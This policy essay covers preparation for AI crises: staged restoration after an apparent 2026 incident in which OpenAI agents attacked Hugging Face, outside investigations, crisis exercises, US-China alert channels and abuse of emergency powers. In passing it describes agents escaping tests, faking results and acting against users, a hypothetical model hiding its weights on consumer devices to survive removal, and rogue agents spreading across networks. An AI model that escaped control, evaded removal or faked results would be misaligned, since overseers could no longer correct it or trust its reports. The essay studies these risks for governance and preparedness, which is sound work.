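Responders at Hugging Face often couldn't tell the real attack tools from the harmless test code the agents had scattered among them, so they rebuilt every system they had doubts about. This came to about a third of the company's infrastructure, according to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*. Rebuilding is expensive, but it spares responders from having to judge each file correctly.

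A more capable system would be harder to remove. Gruetzemacher imagines one that hides pieces of its weights on consumers' devices and restarts when it reads in the news that governments are relaxing their controls. Nothing like this has happened, and he concedes that such a system might run very slowly. Still, the scenario is a reason to keep watching after everything looks normal, and perhaps to avoid announcing exactly when restrictions will end.

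### Bringing services back in stages

Gruetzemacher suggests restarting AI systems in a "safe mode" for diagnosis until engineers have verified that the threat is gone. For a model that hospitals use, the stages might be:

1. Investigators run the model on isolated machines and test the repair.
2. Hospitals get it back in safe mode. It can answer staff, but it can't reach the internet or act by itself, and a person checks its answers.
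3. Hospitals and other essential services get the normal functions back, with extra monitoring.
4. Everyone else returns in steps, for example 1%, 10% and 50% of users, with at least a day between steps.

Each step in releasing a repair needs one condition for moving forward and another for going back. If users hold a million conversations a day and the repair has a fault that shows up in one of every 10,000, releasing it to 1% of conversations would cause about one failure on the first day, compared with 100 for a full release. But a rare fault might not appear during a small release, so engineers should also test for it deliberately.

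The June episode ended roughly in stages, with approved organisations getting Mythos 5 back several days before the public got Fable 5. OpenAI was also more careful after 20 July than it had been two weeks earlier. It decided separately whether each type of work could restart, limited network access, and did not automatically clear even lower-risk hacking tests.

The person who approves a restart should not be someone whose project depends on it. OpenAI plans to specify who may pause work and who may approve restarting it.

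### Finding out what went wrong

OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check its key findings and invited METR and Redwood to study the models' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators worked at OpenAI over a total of six days. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, which is unusually good access. But OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, which excludes both the 27 June decision to let the test continue and the slow response on 19 July.

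METR wants outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models involved and analyse their training data. It had already documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers broke out of tests, faked results or acted against users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, the think tank IAPS urged Congress to ask which internal rules, if any, determine when a company must tell its leaders, the victims and the government.

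Outside investigators could also check a company's claims about its repairs. OpenAI says that its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. Investigators could run the new monitors on the old logs to test this claim and count the false alarms. They should also ask what the on-call staff would have done with the alert, since the staff received an alert in June and let the test run.

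## Testing the plans in exercises

An exercise takes only a few hours of people's time and can reveal a gap, such as OpenAI's missing rule on alerts, before a real incident does. But governments have held exercises for years without becoming much better prepared.

### How organisers build an exercise

A tabletop exercise starts with a scenario and a role for each participant. During the discussion, the organisers release new pieces of information, called injects, at set times. A notetaker records what the participants decide and what they couldn't find out. Afterwards, somebody has to turn the notes into a list of fixes to the plan, each with a person responsible and a deadline.

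For the escaped model in Ohio, a two-hour exercise might run like this:

| Minute | New information | What the organisers watch for |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A cloud company's night engineer reports copies of an unreleased model on rented chips | Who takes the call, and whom they wake |
| 30 | The customer's name is false, and the company's lawyer won't cut it off without an order | Whether anyone can name a law that allows one |
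| 60 | A hospital on the same machines asks to stay connected | Who decides, and on what information |
| 90 | More copies appear at a second company | Whether officials have a contact there |

If two agencies both think they are in charge during an exercise, the organisers have found a fault in the playbook. They should also run a version in which the copies turn out to be a customer's legitimate work, because officials who rehearse only scenarios in which the emergency is real may learn to shut systems down too readily.

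Participants in a tabletop exercise usually sit in one room, which hides some communication problems. In a command-post exercise, they work from their usual desks with their own phones and email, so a wrong phone number delays the response as it would in a crisis.

### RAND's rogue AI exercise

*"Day After" AGI Games* reports that RAND has run hundreds of simulations of AI crises. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, loosely means AI that matches people at every intellectual task.) Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe the one closest to a loss of control in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*. They ran it four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Participants played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president on security, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor.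 Each run took two hours and required no preparation.

In the first turn, a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. A week later in the story, the government confirms that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. They have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows what they want.

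The participants' advice depended mainly on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they regarded it as an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI had launched it, they needed China's help to lock down networks quickly. The United States could hardly do both. They also found some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military systems.

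In every run, participants wanted to switch off vulnerable machines, but they didn't know which machines were vulnerable or whether the government could switch them off. With nothing better available, they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. In the second turn they also wanted to attack the AI agents but weren't sure how, and their ideas ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Two groups discussed what to ask of the public, but couldn't agree on whether civilians should help by destroying dangerous machines, since civilians might destroy equipment that the response needed.

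The exercise pointed to three priorities: the ability to analyse an AI-driven attack quickly, critical infrastructure with backups and secure communications, and a detailed response plan written before the crisis. The July 2026 incident supports the first, because OpenAI took days to recognise that its own models had attacked Hugging Face. However, participants could ask for everything they lacked without paying for it, so the exercise is a poor guide to what a government should buy first.

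The groups were also small, and their makeup varied. Current or former officials filled only 17 of the 50 places. The fourth group was all officials, while the third had one official and 11 analysts, nine of them junior. Four groups can easily miss a problem. If 30% of groups would raise it, there is a 24% chance that none of four would, compared with 3% for ten.

RAND ran another scenario ten times, with 119 participants. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a pandemic that begins with the accidental release of a virus designed by AI. Participants gave the highest priority to biological surveillance and early warning, as one would expect in a pandemic scenario. A government that ran only one of these exercises would get a list of priorities skewed towards that scenario.

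Repeating an exercise also won't settle some disagreements. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), six groups responded to a hypothetical $200 billion Chinese programme to build AGI within a year. Participants who mostly feared falling behind wanted to speed up American work or counter China's. Those who mostly feared the technology were more willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with China. The exercise made this disagreement clear but couldn't show who was right.

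Smith and colleagues plan to rerun their scenario with changes. Some participants may be able to trace the attack quickly, and others may get a ready-made playbook to criticise. The new runs should be more informative than the original ones because RAND could compare groups with and without a capability.

### Exercises with AI companies

The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, held its first AI exercise on 13 June 2024 at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. CISA describes it as the federal government's first exercise with the private sector on AI security incidents. The four-hour exercise involved more than 50 experts. Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, OpenAI and Palantir took part, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). The most practical result was that CISA and the companies learned whom to contact at each other's organizations when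 something goes wrong.

CISA then drafted its collaboration playbook and tested the draft in a second exercise. It invited AI companies as well as critical infrastructure operators that were adding AI to their systems. Testing the draft before publication was sensible because the people who would have to use the plan could still correct it. But CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* mentions only "lessons learned" and lists no specific changes to the text, so it is hard to tell how much the exercises improved the playbook.

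Both exercises dealt with cyber incidents involving AI systems, and neither seems to have tested how to respond to a model that escapes on its own. The contacts may also be out of date, because CISA has lost staff since then.

### What Exercise Cygnus found

Pandemics offer a better test of whether exercises help, because a real pandemic followed. Britain's Exercise Cygnus involved more than 950 people over three days in October 2016. They came from organisations including 13 government departments, the health service, eight local emergency forums and six prisons. It was a command-post exercise built around four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee. In the scenario, flu would infect up to half the population and kill 200,000 to 400,000 people.

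Public Health England's *Annex B* (2020), the report on the exercise, concluded that the command structure was sound but that Britain's plans and capabilities were "currently not sufficient" for a severe pandemic. Some plans referred to organisations that no longer existed. Other organisations had no written plan and relied on what staff remembered from the 2009 swine flu pandemic. Hospitals intended to free beds by moving patients into social care, but local officials doubted that social care could take them.

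These findings were useful, and the report's advice to prepare changes to the law led to the draft flu bill on which the Coronavirus Act was based.

Much of the rest stalled. In October 2020 a minister told Parliament that the government had accepted all 22 recommendations and acted on each, according to Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 20th October 2020* (2020). The Department of Health and Social Care's *Annex A* likewise claims that actions on all 22 "have been taken forward". But the BBC's *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic* reports that the government had completed only eight by June 2020. Both accounts can be true, since a department can act on a recommendation for years without completing it.

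The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) describes how this work tapered off. The ministerial committee responsible for such threats did not meet after February 2017. The board in charge of flu readiness did not meet for a year from November 2018. Matt Hancock, the health secretary from 2018, told the inquiry that the board's existence had reassured him.

### Rehearsing for the wrong disease

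The inquiry concluded that Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic", City AM reported. The 2011 strategy was designed for flu, and it also concentrated on coping with a pandemic, including up to 315,000 extra deaths in the first 15 weeks. It contained too little planning for how to stop one. Cygnus began in the seventh week of an outbreak, so participants could not practise stopping the virus early. According to the inquiry, no exercise in Britain before Covid-19 had tested mass testing, mass contact tracing, compulsory distancing or lockdowns.

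Another exercise in 2016, Alice, dealt with a dangerous infectious disease other than flu. But nobody in the health department or Public Health England considered the two exercises together and asked how Britain might slow a new disease that spread as widely as flu. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, learned only in 2022 that Alice had taken place. Its chief executive said that knowing about issues such as quarantine would have changed local planning.

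RAND's exercise has a similar weakness. The rogue agents have already caused deaths when the discussion begins, and by the second turn they have spread worldwide, at which point many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible. The exercise mostly tests how a government would cope with a disaster, not how it would act in the hours when it might still prevent one. An exercise that was less dramatic and began with an alert like OpenAI's would probably be more useful.

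### Crimson Contagion

The United States also had a warning, from a series called Crimson Contagion. The series began with internal discussions in January 2019, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) held the main exercise from 13 to 16 August, according to City of Chicago (2019). The main exercise involved 12 states and was the department's most extensive of its kind, according to *Pandemic Data for HHS's Crimson Contagion Exercise* by IEM, a contractor that supplied data for it. The scenario was again influenza. Travellers brought the strain from China, and it made 110 million Americans ill.

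According to a summary of the draft findings in a copy of a Wikipedia article on Knowledge (XXG), the government lacked the funds for a severe pandemic, and participants were unclear about which federal agency did what. There was confusion between HHS and FEMA, the disaster agency. None of these problems depended on the disease being flu.

According to HuffPost, The New York Times found that the Trump administration did little about many of the lessons from Crimson Contagion. But the administration had little time to act. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) is dated January 2020, when the coronavirus was already spreading. Cygnus is stronger evidence of neglect, because the British government had more than three years to act before the pandemic.

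The two cases suggest that exercises are good at finding problems but do little to get them fixed. Nobody can say how the pandemic would have gone without them, but the draft bill shows that an exercise can be useful when somebody finishes the work it prompts.

### Britain's assessment of 23 capabilities

In 2026 the British government carried out its National Capabilities Assessment, an internal review of how ready it is to respond to serious emergencies. The review covered all 23 of the government's response capabilities, and for the first time a dedicated red team had the job of challenging the assessment. This is a stronger test than a single exercise because it covers capabilities that many emergencies require, and because the red team makes it harder for departments to overrate their own work.

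The assessment still has limits. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) mentions "systemic findings" but doesn't list them, so outsiders can't check what the government does about them. The assessment also measures readiness against reasonable worst-case scenarios, although the inquiry had asked the government to stop relying on a single scenario for each risk. Officials are reviewing that method and plan to make changes from 2027. A review like this can also confirm that a team and a plan exist without showing that they work at night and under pressure.

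Because AI is classed as a chronic risk, Mengesha and colleagues call the assessment Britain's only active route to preparing for a sudden AI crisis. They point out that no named body is responsible for working out which capabilities departments would need in such a crisis. Without that work, even a tough red team would be testing a list of capabilities drawn up for other emergencies.

### What an exercise can't show

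Exercises are best at revealing organisational faults, such as two people who both think they are in charge, a missing phone number, a plan nobody has read, or a legal power that turns out not to exist. These faults are present before the exercise begins, so the scenario doesn't have to be realistic in every detail to reveal them.

An exercise can't show how likely a crisis is or how a real AI system would behave. RAND set its attack in late 2025 or early 2026, but the exercise wasn't a forecast, so it isn't discredited because no such attack happened. RAND's agents took over factories because the organisers wrote that into the story, and when participants asked what a rogue AI might want, nobody present could know. Engineers can learn more about AI behaviour by testing real models in isolation, and they can check whether a shutdown works by carrying one out.

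Exercises also involve guessing how markets and the public would react. Public Health England admitted that participants in the pandemic exercise Cygnus had relied on "unsubstantiated assumptions" about how people would react, partly because the exercise had no live news coverage. In an AI exercise, someone would have to invent how depositors respond when their bank goes offline.

Organisers can also steer the result. If they write a scenario in which only a new shutdown power would help, participants will probably ask for one. Their request is weak evidence that the government should have it, especially if no version of the exercise includes a false alarm or a minister who misuses the power.

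### Telling a test from a ritual

The inquiry found that reports on pandemic exercises had become "an end in themselves". An outsider can look for several signs that an AI exercise is more than that:

- The people who would do the work take part. Only eight of 42 local forums joined Cygnus. For AI, the list should include night staff at cloud companies as well as senior officials.
- The hard decision comes during the exercise, while participants can still get it wrong. Cygnus started too late for that.
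- The organisers publish the scenario and the main failures, leaving out details that would help an attacker. CISA has posted the scenario of its first exercise. The British government published a redacted report on Cygnus only in 2020, four years afterwards. Candour is difficult, because, as the National Academies note, fear of liability discourages frank reports.
- Each finding has an owner and a date, and somebody outside the department counts how many are complete. Phrases such as "taken forward" are a bad sign. Britain has promised independent panels to examine its plans for the largest emergencies, but by July 2026 it had run only a pilot.
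- Something changes that an outsider can check, such as a clause in the playbook or a staffed phone line.
- The organisers test the same weakness again, preferably without warning. If the night engineer couldn't reach the duty officer in March, somebody should ring the number at 3 a.m. in June.

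## Preparing to act with other governments

Participants in RAND's rogue AI exercise needed China's help to lock down networks, but American law cannot require China to provide it. Many serious AI incidents could raise the same problem, because the developer, the computers running the model and the people it harms may be in three different countries.

When a developer withdraws a model, users in every country lose it, as hospitals in Britain did after the American order of June 2026. Governments therefore need to warn each other before they shut down a system, and they need each other's help to stop one that is running abroad.

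### The case for having agreements ready

In March 2026, four Chatham House researchers argued in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* that binding international agreement on AI was close to impossible, but that a crisis might briefly change this (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026). They describe several obstacles. The United States has no incentive to constrain its AI companies through a treaty, because it can regulate them at home if it chooses. China can't accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential weights and training methods. Most other countries care more about getting the technology than about regulating it, and international bodies can't enforce much.

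A sudden and highly visible disaster can temporarily overcome such obstacles. Leaders see the harm inaction does, and opponents find it harder to block a proposal. This period ends when attention shifts or another crisis begins. States with a draft ready can act in time, while others may have to accept rules they didn't write. Wilkinson and colleagues call this approach second-best and stress that they don't want a crisis.

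They focus mainly on the agreement that follows a crisis. A government whose hospitals are under attack more urgently needs a foreign official who will answer the phone and can get a machine switched off.

### How three earlier crises turned out

Wilkinson and colleagues compare the 2007–08 financial crisis, the Covid-19 pandemic and WannaCry, a malicious program that locked the files on infected computers and demanded a ransom. In May 2017, WannaCry reached more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It cost Britain's health service £92 million. The paper sets out four conditions for a crisis to produce lasting rules, and the table applies them to these three cases.

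| Condition | Financial crisis | WannaCry | Covid-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem is clear | Yes, regulators understood how bank failures spread | Mostly; it used a known software flaw, but the culprit was unknown at first | No, governments disputed where the virus came from |
| It harms all major powers alike | Yes | Partly; it spread widely and at random | It reached everyone, but governments blamed each other |
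| People accept the experts' authority | Yes, that of central banks | Yes, that of Britain's new cyber security centre | No, expertise became a political issue |
| Coordinating bodies already exist | Yes, including the G20 | In Britain, but not internationally | Only a weakened World Health Organization |
| Result | New capital rules for banks and the Financial Stability Board | Reforms in Britain, little international change | A Pandemic Agreement with important gaps |

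The conditions are plausible, but the evidence for them is thin. They come from the same three cases they are supposed to explain, and only the financial crisis meets all four conditions. Covid-19 killed more than 7 million people by the official count and hurt every major power, so shared harm alone is not enough. The World Health Organization existed before the pandemic, so the last condition must mean a body with real authority, and that authority is hard to judge until a crisis tests it. Even the successful response to the financial crisis had losers, since poorer countries had little say in the new banking rules.

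At present, the international response to an escaped AI model would probably look more like the response to Covid-19 than the response to the financial crisis. Investigators may need days to learn whose model it is, as OpenAI's investigators did in July. One country may suffer while its rival gains, and no international body is clearly responsible for coordinating the response.

Cooperation is more promising in an AI crisis confined to one sector, such as banking, where regulators already know each other. Wilkinson and colleagues likewise think that narrow technical crises may suit rapid cooperation, although they expect comprehensive rules only after all the major powers have suffered damage. Governments therefore have good reason to begin with finance and healthcare instead of a general AI treaty.

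### Drafts that were ready in time

The Kigali Amendment of 2016 is an example of a text prepared in advance. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, had made industry give up chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Many companies switched to hydrofluorocarbons, which don't harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. The United States led work on an amendment to phase them down. Negotiators also met informally, so they could explore ideas without committing their governments. A full draft existed years before enough governments would accept it, so negotiators already had a text when the politics changed.

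The example suggests that a draft helps, though Wilkinson and colleagues don't estimate how much time this one saved. It doesn't support the other half of the argument, because no sudden crisis opened the way for the draft. The negotiators were also amending a treaty that already had members, a secretariat and a fund for poorer countries, and no such treaty exists for AI.

Chernobyl, which the paper mentions more briefly, is a better comparison. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and five months later governments adopted a convention that requires a country to give early warning of a nuclear accident if radiation could spread abroad. They negotiated it at the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had published guidelines on such warnings the year before. An AI convention could be equally narrow, settling who must warn whom, how soon and with what information, and leaving aside the much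 harder question of who may build which AI systems.

### What exists today

Some procedures wouldn't need a treaty. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI, and that the UN's office for digital technologies could write a procedure for incidents that cross borders. They also want governments to agree on "red lines", such as the use of AI to design a biological weapon, that would trigger a reporting procedure when crossed. All of these were proposals as of March 2026.

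Links between the government institutes that test AI are further along. Institutes in several countries belong to an international network, have tested models together and have agreements with developers. Their engineers would know whom to call in a crisis, but the institutes mostly do research. The Chatham House paper recommends giving them a formal role in crises and basing rapid-response teams in the network, starting with allies that already share intelligence. This seems the easiest step to take soon. However, China was not among the network's ten founding members in 2024, so the network may not help much with a model running there. Chinese and Western scientists do meet in the unofficial International Dialogues on AI Safety, but they have no power to give orders.

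For rival governments, the usual model is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis. It has always carried written messages, which leave less room for mistranslation than phone calls.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents in September 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September and kept export controls on chips out of the discussion (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Four days later, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry whether China had agreed to a hotline. The spokesman neither confirmed nor denied it and suggested asking the responsible department (Yicai, *中美是否同意建立关于AI安全的紧急联络热线？*, 2026). The same day, China's commerce ministry said the two countries had held their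 first AI dialogue as part of their trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

Both governments confirmed the channel after President Xi's visit to Washington that week. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) describes it as a "communication channel for AI-related incidents" and reports that another round of the dialogue would follow in November. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The channel therefore seems to rest on matching announcements, which either side could quietly drop.

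The American and Chinese announcements differ slightly in wording. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, but the Chinese statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) still uses "AI". This difference is harmless in itself, but a disagreement about what counts as a serious incident would be harmful.

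In mid-November, public statements still didn't specify who would staff the US-China channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A week earlier, Bessent had said the two sides also expected to exchange good practice on testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 19 November, Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Xinhua's account of the meeting, *Xi meets Trump* (2026), doesn't mention the channel.

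Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, has proposed a more specific arrangement, a secure line to China modelled on the one to Moscow. Her proposal at least begins to set a threshold for using the line, which would be for major malfunctions, loss of control and other serious incidents that threaten either country's security, according to IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* (2026).

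In the September agreement, two rivals agreed to warn each other without waiting for a catastrophe, so modest cooperation may not need one. This doesn't refute the Chatham House claim about binding rules, because the warning channel doesn't limit either side's AI programme.

### One incident in three countries

Suppose a developer in country A loses control of an unreleased model. The model copies itself to rented chips in country B and attacks hospitals in country C.

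| Government | What it must ask for | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A, home of the developer | B should disconnect the copies, keep the records and not study the weights. C should share its logs of the attack. | A promise about the weights that A can trust, and perhaps an export licence to send B technical details |
| B, where the chips are | A should explain what is running and how to recognise other copies. C should send evidence that will satisfy the cloud company or a judge. | A law that lets officials act when the harm is abroad |
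| C, where the hospitals are | B should disconnect the machines and identify the customer. A should find out whether one of its developers made the model. | Numbers to call in A and B, and any power to make either of them act |

C has the most urgent need and the least information. Its investigators see an attack coming from B and may conclude that B's government is behind it. They don't know that A is involved. If C asks B, B asks A, and A asks its developers, and each step takes two hours, identifying the model takes six hours. C would save two of those hours by sending its first message to every country with a frontier developer as well as to B.

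Some governments can already get some of the evidence through the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime. Its members keep 24-hour contact points and can ask each other to preserve computer records quickly. But the convention is for criminal investigations, not for switching off a running system, and China hasn't joined.

When an attack on one country is run from machines in another, the host country's own law could be the biggest obstacle to stopping it. British ministers, for example, can use their emergency powers only against a threat of serious damage in the UK, so an attack run from machines in Slough on hospitals in Canada might not qualify. Legislators who draft a standby power should include serious harm in other countries among its triggers, so that the only government able to reach the machines has the authority to act.

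A should also warn C before ordering the developer to withdraw a related model that is on public sale, because C's hospitals may be using that model to defend themselves.

A and B could settle much of this in advance with a two-page protocol. B would disconnect suspicious machines for, say, 72 hours after receiving an agreed kind of evidence, and would keep their contents sealed until A and B decided what to do with them. A warning would not count as an admission of fault.

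### Why rivals might not cooperate

A government that reports an escaped model reveals a weakness, so it may prefer to keep quiet. A government may also raise a false alarm to make a rival switch off valuable systems, or use a real emergency to get ahead while the rival is responding to it. The facts that responders need most, such as how the model was trained and how it gets around defences, may be military or commercial secrets.

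Much evidence supports this pessimism. Asia Times reported that before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators claimed Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. By late November, new American curbs on AI chips were straining relations again, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). Existing hotlines have failed too. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary, according to the Pentagon.

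But a useful alert requires less trust than these objections imply. A government can tell its rival that an escaped model is running at certain addresses without revealing how the model was trained, and the rival can check the machines itself. Suppose a check costs $100,000 and could prevent $1 billion of damage if the alert is genuine. By the earlier test, which weighs the damage avoided against the cost of acting, checking is worthwhile if more than one alert in 10,000 is genuine. Closing a whole data centre at a cost of $500 million would be worthwhile only if more than half were genuine.

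An alert from a rival government should prompt an inspection, never an automatic shutdown. Wilkinson and colleagues want national emergency powers to activate automatically under defined conditions, but if a foreign warning were one of those conditions, a hostile government could trigger them at will.

Hiding an incident is also risky when the victims are abroad. Hugging Face discovered the July attack before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. If a government stays silent in such a case, the victim may accuse it of a deliberate attack, and a prompt warning is the easiest way to avoid that. The incentive to warn is weaker when the model escapes from a secret military programme, and it disappears when the attack is deliberate.

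Governments can also make the channel more reliable by using it when nothing is wrong. Operators in Washington and Moscow exchange test messages every hour. The United States and China could do the same, and could also report a few minor incidents to each other every year so that duty officers get used to the forms, the translations and their counterparts.

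## Preventing the abuse of emergency powers

Whether a shutdown power is worth having depends largely on how often officials would misuse it. In the earlier illustration, a country was better off without the power if the yearly chance of misuse was above 0.6%. That threshold rose to 3.6% if a short time limit and quick court review reduced the damage. Both figures came from invented costs, but there is real evidence on how governments use emergency powers.

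### States of emergency and democratic decline

*Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. If the yearly chance of erosion were otherwise 2%, for example, it would rise to 3.5%, and most emergencies would still pass without lasting harm to democracy.

The two researchers described an earlier version of this work in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019). They took 54 cases of serious democratic erosion or collapse from V-Dem, an institute that collects the judgements of more than 3,000 experts on individual countries. They compared these cases with records of declared emergencies, allowing for other influences such as economic development and inequality. The estimate in that earlier version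 was a 59% increase, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

The risk of abuse seems to depend on the type of emergency. *The abuse of emergency provisions* (Peltz) examined established democracies between 1973 and 2018. Emergencies declared over natural disasters were not associated with democratic decline, but those declared over domestic man-made events were. An AI emergency could resemble either type. A government might well blame a cyberattack on the opposition, but nobody has a political motive to blame the opposition for an escaped model.

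Greater emergency powers may not improve the response to a crisis. Across up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, natural disasters killed more people, relative to the number affected, where the constitution gave the executive more emergency powers. The power to suspend basic rights accounted for most of the difference. This is mainly a warning about broad powers, such as press censorship, that do not directly reduce the danger. It applies less to the power to disconnect a machine, which stops the AI model running on it.

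Governments also break their own emergency rules fairly often. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) classed 115 of 853 declarations as unlawful, or 13.5%. If officials used an AI shutdown power once every ten years on average and misused it 13.5% of the time, the yearly chance of misuse would be about 1.3%. That is too high for the loosely drafted power in the earlier illustration but acceptable for the one with safeguards. This estimate is rough. The 853 declarations include many by autocracies, which break the rules more often, but the unlawful count leaves out lawful emergencies that served a bad purpose.

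### Why the link may not be causal

An emergency and a democratic decline can have the same cause. A coup attempt or an insurgency may lead a government both to declare an emergency and to weaken its courts and press, and the decline might have happened without the declaration. The cause may also run the other way, since a leader who already intends to silence opponents has a reason to declare an emergency. The measurement may also be flawed if experts lower a country's democracy score partly because it is under emergency rule.

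The essay *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* tentatively concludes that terrorist attacks damage democracy less through emergency powers than through the growth of the security services and a harsher style of politics.

Turkey shows how hard it is to separate these causes. Democracy there was already declining when part of the army attempted a coup in 2016. President Erdoğan then declared an emergency that let him issue decrees with the force of law. Good Authority reports that the government jailed more than 40,000 people, dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs and closed 1,500 civil groups. The emergency didn't start the decline, but Erdoğan could hardly have done so much so quickly without the decrees.

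The Israel Democracy Institute's *Summary* of a study of Turkey and four other countries reports that Hungary's government has kept overlapping emergencies running since 2015, over migration, Covid-19 and the war in Ukraine. All five countries had suffered democratic decline, so the study can't show how often emergencies lead to it. The institute says the connection is not inevitable.

A dormant power seems most dangerous when a government that is already attacking its opponents inherits it. The legislators who create the power can't know who will hold it in ten years.

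### American emergencies that never end

In the 1970s a US Senate committee discovered that four outdated national emergencies were still in force, one of them from the start of the Korean War. Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 to prevent this. *Restoring Congressional Oversight Over Emergency Powers*, by Goitein (2024) of the Brennan Center, reports that presidents had declared 79 emergencies under the Act by May 2024 and that 43 were still in force. The average emergency had lasted nearly a decade. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) counted 91 declarations as of February 2026, and the Cato Institute has counted 50 active emergencies. The oldest, over the hostage crisis in Iran, dates from 1979.

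The Act requires Congress to consider every six months whether to end each emergency. Goitein calculates that Congress should have met more than 90 times to do this, but before 2019 only one member had introduced a resolution to end an emergency. Congress also lost its best tool in 1983, when the Supreme Court ruled that it could not end an emergency without the president's signature. In 2019 Congress voted twice to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but Trump vetoed both resolutions.

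These figures make the domestic problem look larger than it was, because most of the emergencies served mainly to impose sanctions on foreigners. As of 2024, nearly 70% of the powers that a declaration makes available had never been used. But a president can use an old declaration for a new purpose, as Trump did in 2017 when he relied on the emergency declared after the September 11 attacks to deal with a shortage of Air Force pilots.

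Presidents have since shown less restraint. Goitein (2025) points out in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* that Trump declared a record nine emergencies in the first eight months of his second term. She considers most of them attempts to get around Congress. She also criticises President Biden, who used an emergency power to forgive student loans when Congress had not, until the Supreme Court stopped him.

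*One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) counts presidential orders that mention an emergency, excluding those on foreign sanctions. Trump issued about as many in one year as any other recent president did in a whole tenure. The measure is crude, since a harmless order can mention an emergency. One of Diamond's examples bears directly on AI. On his first day back in office, Trump declared an energy emergency, saying that America produced too little energy. Diamond doubts that this was the real reason, because the administration was blocking wind farms at the same time. The declaration let the president waive limits on directing investment under the Defense Production Act, and the waiver requires only a declared emergency.

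A law that requires only a declared emergency, as the House bill on the Defense Production Act usually would, therefore gives little protection.

### A power that President Nixon said he didn't want

In 1970 inflation in the United States was close to 6%. President Nixon opposed controls on prices and wages, partly because he had worked in the wartime agency that ran them. The Democrats who controlled Congress gave him the power to impose them anyway, by attaching it to a renewal of the Defense Production Act that he wanted. Many of them probably expected him not to use the power, which would let them blame him for rising prices.

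The law had almost no trigger. The president could issue whatever orders he thought appropriate to stabilise prices, rents, wages and salaries, as long as he didn't push them below their level in May 1970. Nixon signed it on 15 August 1970 and said he did not intend to use the power. It was due to expire the following February, but Congress kept extending it.

On 15 August 1971, exactly a year after signing the law that allowed it, Nixon went on television and froze nearly all prices, wages and rents for 90 days. He had agreed the plan with a few advisers over a weekend at Camp David. Unemployment was about 6%, foreign governments were losing confidence in the dollar, and he faced an election the next year. The freeze was popular, and he won the election easily.

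The 90-day freeze led to almost three years of controls. Nixon replaced the freeze with boards that approved increases, relaxed the controls in early 1973, and imposed a second freeze that June. Farmers and manufacturers held back goods they could sell only at a loss, and some foods became scarce. The power expired in April 1974. Inflation was then above 10%, partly because of the oil crisis. Congress had by then passed a separate law on oil, and oil price controls lasted until 1981.

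A union of meat workers challenged the freeze in court and lost. The judges accepted the law partly because it was due to expire soon and partly because they could review how officials applied it. But Congress extended the law twice more. A time limit can therefore persuade a court to accept a very broad power but do little to restrict how long that power lasts.

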